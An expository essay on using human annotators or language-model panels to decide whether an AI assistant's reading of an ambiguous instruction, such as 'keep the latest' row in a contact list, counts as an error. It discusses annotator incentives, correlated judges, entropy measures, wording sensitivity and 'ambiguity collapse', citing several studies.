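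| Follows D and saves the result as a new file | Wrong | Acceptable, since nothing is lost |
| Follows D and overwrites the only copy | Wrong | Should have asked or made a backup |
| Asks which of Ana Ruiz's numbers to keep | None chosen yet | Acceptable |

With a single pass mark, the developer would have to treat the second assistant like the first or like the fourth. Raising the acceptance threshold for assistants that delete records would only partly help, because A would stay in the set at any threshold up to 0.95, and acting on A can still destroy a good phone number. If the developer judges the decision separately, the reference set can stay the same whether or not a backup exists.

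The same panel can help judge both which readings are acceptable and whether the assistant should ask before acting. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators whether they would need clarification before acting, and the contact-list developer could add that question after the annotators have marked the acceptable readings. The annotators would need to know whether the file has a backup, because that affects whether the assistant should ask, though not what "keep the latest" means. They might also point out that the assistant could remove rows that are identical in every field without asking, since A, B and C all require it, and leave Ana Ruiz's two rows alone until the owner replies.

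## What acceptance by a panel does and does not establish

A developer who passes an assistant for following reading B (keep the lowest row) because seventeen of twenty people accept it is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. The annotators are competent readers.
2. They have the context that the assistant had.
3. They judge independently of one another.
4. A reading that many such people accept is one that a careful assistant could adopt.
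5. So an assistant that adopts it has not made an error.

"Error" here means a misreading, so the owner of the list may still dislike a result that contains no error. Even this modest conclusion depends on all four premises, and each can be false.

### Competent readers in a hurry

Competent annotators may still accept any plausible reading if working faster raises their hourly pay. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, paid annotators $2.00 to label the emotions in five to ten social media posts, which took about eight to ten minutes. That is $12 to $15 an hour, but an annotator who rushed through in four minutes would have earned $30 an hour. In a contact-list survey with a flat fee, the fastest way to finish is to glance at each reading and accept whatever sounds sensible.

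Li and colleagues discarded answers that contradicted themselves, such as those marking a post as both "neutral" and angry, and removed people who often gave them. The contact-list developer could do something similar by asking annotators which phone number Ana Ruiz would have under each reading they accepted. Anyone who accepts C (merge the rows) and answers 555-0148 hasn't understood C, which keeps the newer number. This check also gives annotators less to gain from rushing. It won't catch people who understand C but are too generous in accepting readings, so the developer still needs a decoy.

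### What the annotators couldn't know

Suppose the owner told the assistant last week not to trust the "last updated" dates. Annotators who see only the file and the instruction will still accept A (keep the most recently updated row). An assistant that has the owner's message and does A anyway has made an error, even if nineteen of twenty annotators accept A.

The remedy is to show annotators everything the assistant could see. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, using essays from a mock Thai bar examination. Human examiners and language models graded each essay with the same question, official grading rules and official answer in front of them.

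But shared context can't reveal a wish that the author never expressed, and a whole panel can miss what a writer meant. Li and colleagues had 123 people submit 729 of their own posts and label the emotions in them, then had six other people label each post. Agreement between the six people's majority label and the author's label ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

Emotions are a hard case because people often post without trying to make their feelings clear, whereas someone who gives an instruction wants to be understood. The evidence from contracts is more encouraging. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) treats the term the parties wrote as the correct answer, and finds that different legal actors and methods of interpretation can recover it from the surrounding context. Presumably a panel's accuracy depends on how much evidence of the author's purpose the context contains.

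The objection about hidden intentions also has a good reply, which is that the assistant can't read minds either. If the owner meant something that no annotator guessed, and nothing in the file or the conversation suggested it, a careful human helper would have made the same mistake. It seems fairer to call that a misunderstanding than a misreading. Still, an acceptance share doesn't measure how often particular users got what they wanted. If the people who wrote the test instructions are available, the developer should ask them what they meant and separately report how often the assistant matched it.

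### Twenty people or twenty copies of one person?

Twenty judgments are worth more than one only if the judges don't all have the same blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from survey research. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the judges provide as much information as

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *φ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, twenty annotators are worth about seven. A confusing answer form could produce that much correlation, and so could a chatbot that several annotators consult.

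Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, which labelled items from ChaosNLI. On one of three datasets, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Across all three, they were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while ten human labels per item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. The calculation treats any departure from the majority of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators as an error, so it counts a valid second reading shared by several people as a shared mistake. That can't fully explain the result for the models, because they were still equivalent to only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

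Ignoring the correlation between votes on the same item makes results look more certain than they are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges compared pairs of AI replies. Counting every vote as a separate observation gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples of 100 pairs, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once. Similarly, a developer who has twenty annotators each judge 100 instructions doesn't have 2,000 independent observations.

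A uniform pool may also replace the developer's reading with its own. In the Thai study, three certified examiners agreed closely on ten of fifteen essay answers. They split on a question where some candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the grading rules didn't cover. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. If the panel had included only examiners like the first two, the strict reading would not have appeared and agreement would have looked excellent. One strict examiner and a few essays are weak evidence that other examiners share the strict reading, but the rules do allow it.

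Even a uniform pool is usually better than one developer, since it can still reveal a split like the one between A and B. Varying the pool also helps, though perhaps less than expected. Li and colleagues compared annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race with annotators who differed on at least two of these. The first group matched the authors' labels better, but the scores were only 0.32 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a spreadsheet instruction, people's jobs and the software they use probably matter more than their age. The developer should also limit the claim to the pool. For example, a panel of American office workers can support the claim that a reading is acceptable to American office workers.

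### Acceptable, but nobody's choice

Suppose seventeen of the twenty annotators accepted B but none chose it first. All twenty would then think that another reading fits better. A careful assistant would need a reason to adopt B, such as a habit of the owner's that the annotators didn't know about. The fourth premise is therefore too simple, because people can accept a reading as possible while agreeing that it is a poor choice.

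The reply is that a possible reading is still not a misreading, and the test is for misreadings. That seems right, but the difficulty is still a reason to report first choices beside acceptance shares. It doesn't arise for B in the actual survey, because seven annotators chose B first. Only one chose C first, which is another reason to treat C as doubtful.

### The developer still chooses the panel

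A developer who picks the pool, the guidelines and the threshold can shape the result without changing any answers. Studies that use models as judges suggest how much the choice of panel can matter. *BMMS* (2026), which measures whether language models follow written rules, had three models judge GPT-4o on the same 40 tests. One judge found that it broke a hard rule in 35.0% of them, another in 22.5% and the third in 42.5%. *SpecEval* (2025) reports smaller differences, but two of its judges slightly favoured their own outputs when applying their own maker's rules.

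Guidelines matter as much. In *BMMS*, some rules lost an exemption when they became test items. One test item kept the original prohibition but omitted the clause that excused breaking the rule when obeying it would enable a worse harm, so behaviour that the original rule allowed could count as a violation.

More detailed guidelines don't remove the problem. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds that annotators in existing datasets had too much freedom in deciding which of two AI replies better fits a set of principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that some of this freedom is unavoidable, because a principle like "avoid harm" doesn't specify how to weigh it against other principles. Strict guidelines only transfer the freedom to whoever writes them, which defeats the purpose of descriptive annotation.

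The developer can't avoid making these choices, but can make most of them before seeing what the assistant does, and publish them.

| Choice | What to fix and publish in advance |
|---|---|
| Annotators | Where they come from, how many there are, their languages and jobs, and how they are paid |
| Material | The file and conversation they see, the guidelines, and the exact questions |
| Readings | The starting list, the decoys, and the rule for adding readings that annotators suggest |
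| Exclusions | Which failed checks remove an answer, and which remove a person |
| Threshold | The number, whether a reading exactly at that number passes, and how to report disputed readings |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* follows this practice in one of its analyses, where it compares a difference between model families with a threshold registered beforehand.

Some decisions have to wait for the data, such as whether two answers in different words express the same reading and whether the assistant's finished file fits B. People who don't know which assistant they are judging can make these decisions. Publishing the individual answers also lets critics apply a different threshold. These steps let other people see the choice of pool and object to it, but they don't make a badly chosen pool a good one, since a developer can announce a bad choice in advance too.

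### Language models as the panel

Models are cheap enough to run on thousands of cases, more than any human panel could cover. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used five models as the "reasonable interpreters" of written rules for AI. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. One requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Each model then judged whether replies in real conversations complied with the rules.

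He and colleagues measured disagreement by *entropy*. If *p*_y is the share of interpreters who give answer *y*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ_y *p*_y · log₂ *p*_y

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when two answers get half the votes each. Five models that split four to one have an entropy of 0.72. For the contact list, the first choices give

*H* = −(0.55 · log₂ 0.55 + 0.35 · log₂ 0.35 + 2 · 0.05 · log₂ 0.05) = 1.44 bits

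The entropy of four readings is at most 2 bits, so 1.44 bits is a wide spread. Like a measure of agreement, entropy doesn't show which readings are reasonable.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including the one about humanity's benefit, they disagreed in more than 85%. Telling all five to interpret a rule the same way, such as narrowly, usually reduced the disagreement.

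Rewriting the rules also reduced disagreement. In this experiment, a single model played twelve interpreters, each using a different strategy borrowed from legal practice. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. When the new version required replies to "not promote or condone" them, average entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. But the new version is a different rule, because a reply about baking bread satisfies it and arguably breaks the original, though most of the seven people who checked the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

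Models may also fail to represent the range of human readers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the Thai essays. On the disputed answers, 22 of them scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Three leading models agreed with each other more than the human examiners did on the fifteen answers (alpha of 0.77 versus 0.36), largely because none of them graded as the strict examiner did. Choosing a model by its agreement with the human panel would make this problem worse, since a model that graded like the strict examiner would show low agreement.

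Disagreement among models is more informative than agreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The models' kappa was only 0.42, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principles. Such disagreement is a useful sign that a rule needs work, while unanimity is weaker evidence that a reading is right. In Kohli's study, all nine models agreed on 319 items from one dataset, but their answer differed from the human majority's on 9.1% of them.

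### Do models read legal language as people do?

Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English might be the best way to settle the ordinary meaning of a law. Another American judge, Kevin Newsom, has tried asking language models, in a case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He reasoned that models learn from text of all kinds, from novels to gossip magazines, and so can predict how ordinary people use words.

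Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 insurance scenarios for which Waldon and colleagues had collected people's answers. They asked 15 models about each scenario using nine wordings. Some wordings differed only slightly, such as ending the question with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one wording reversed the model's answer.

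Some of those wordings would also be hard for people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the models were fully consistent only a third of the time. GPT-4 did better than most, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the scenarios.

GPT-4 also came closest to people's answers. It predicted the human majority 83% of the time, though only after the researchers had used the human data to set the cut-off between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the house. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4's answer strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage.

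Others read similar numbers more favourably. Purushothama and colleagues discuss a study in which GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases. Its author concluded that models track public consensus at least as well as courts do. Most of the 15 models were also small or had little training beyond predicting text. In a follow-up the paper describes, GPT-5 was fairly steady across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still matched people's poorly. Better models may therefore give steadier answers without becoming a good substitute for a human panel.

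Until they do, a developer who uses models also needs to publish the wording of the question. Otherwise the developer can easily keep rewording it until the models accept the reading the assistant happened to choose. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping".

### When an acceptable reading closes a question

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a harm that would remain even if a model always chose a reading that 95% of people accept. They call it *ambiguity collapse*. It occurs when a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what the term should mean.

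One of their examples is a manager who asks a model which applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or how well someone works in a team. Suppose nineteen of twenty annotators accept the productivity reading. A single manager who ranks applicants that way does little harm. But if an assistant used by thousands of employers ranks them that way without saying so, good leaders with average output will lose out at all of them, though nobody decided that they should. The panel can't detect this because it judges one instruction at a time.

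People and institutions also settle unclear terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because one system answers so many people, because users tend to treat a polished answer as final, and because there is usually no way to appeal. A court that interprets a word has to give reasons that later courts can criticise. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. A yes or no from the model hides that some books, such as the Bible, are borderline cases that people might want to argue about.

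On this view, He and colleagues are wrong to treat disagreement among models mainly as noise. If all five models agreed about what benefits humanity, a contested moral judgment would look like a settled fact, which could be worse than open disagreement.

The argument is much stronger for "qualified" or "harmful" than for "latest", since the public doesn't need to debate which of Ana Ruiz's numbers to keep. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. An assistant that must choose can at least state its reading, for example "I kept each person's most recently updated row, which removed 555-0148 for Ana Ruiz", so the owner can dispute that specific choice.

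An assistant that only says "maybe" hasn't told the user what else a situation could mean. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, asked three models about ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no obvious reason. Only 9 of 72 answers left the question open. The other 63 used words like "maybe" but still steered the user toward one conclusion. The standard was strict, because any advice that assumed one interpretation counted as closing the question. A single researcher coded the answers, which came from models available in March 2025.

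Stating the reading helps the individual user, but most people may still accept the default, so the default's effect across thousands of employers could remain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest showing several interpretations side by side. They also describe a content-moderation system that has a model judge each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to the policy's writers when the verdicts differ. A model whose answers change with the wording is an unreliable guide to what words mean, but the changes can show which questions people still need to settle.
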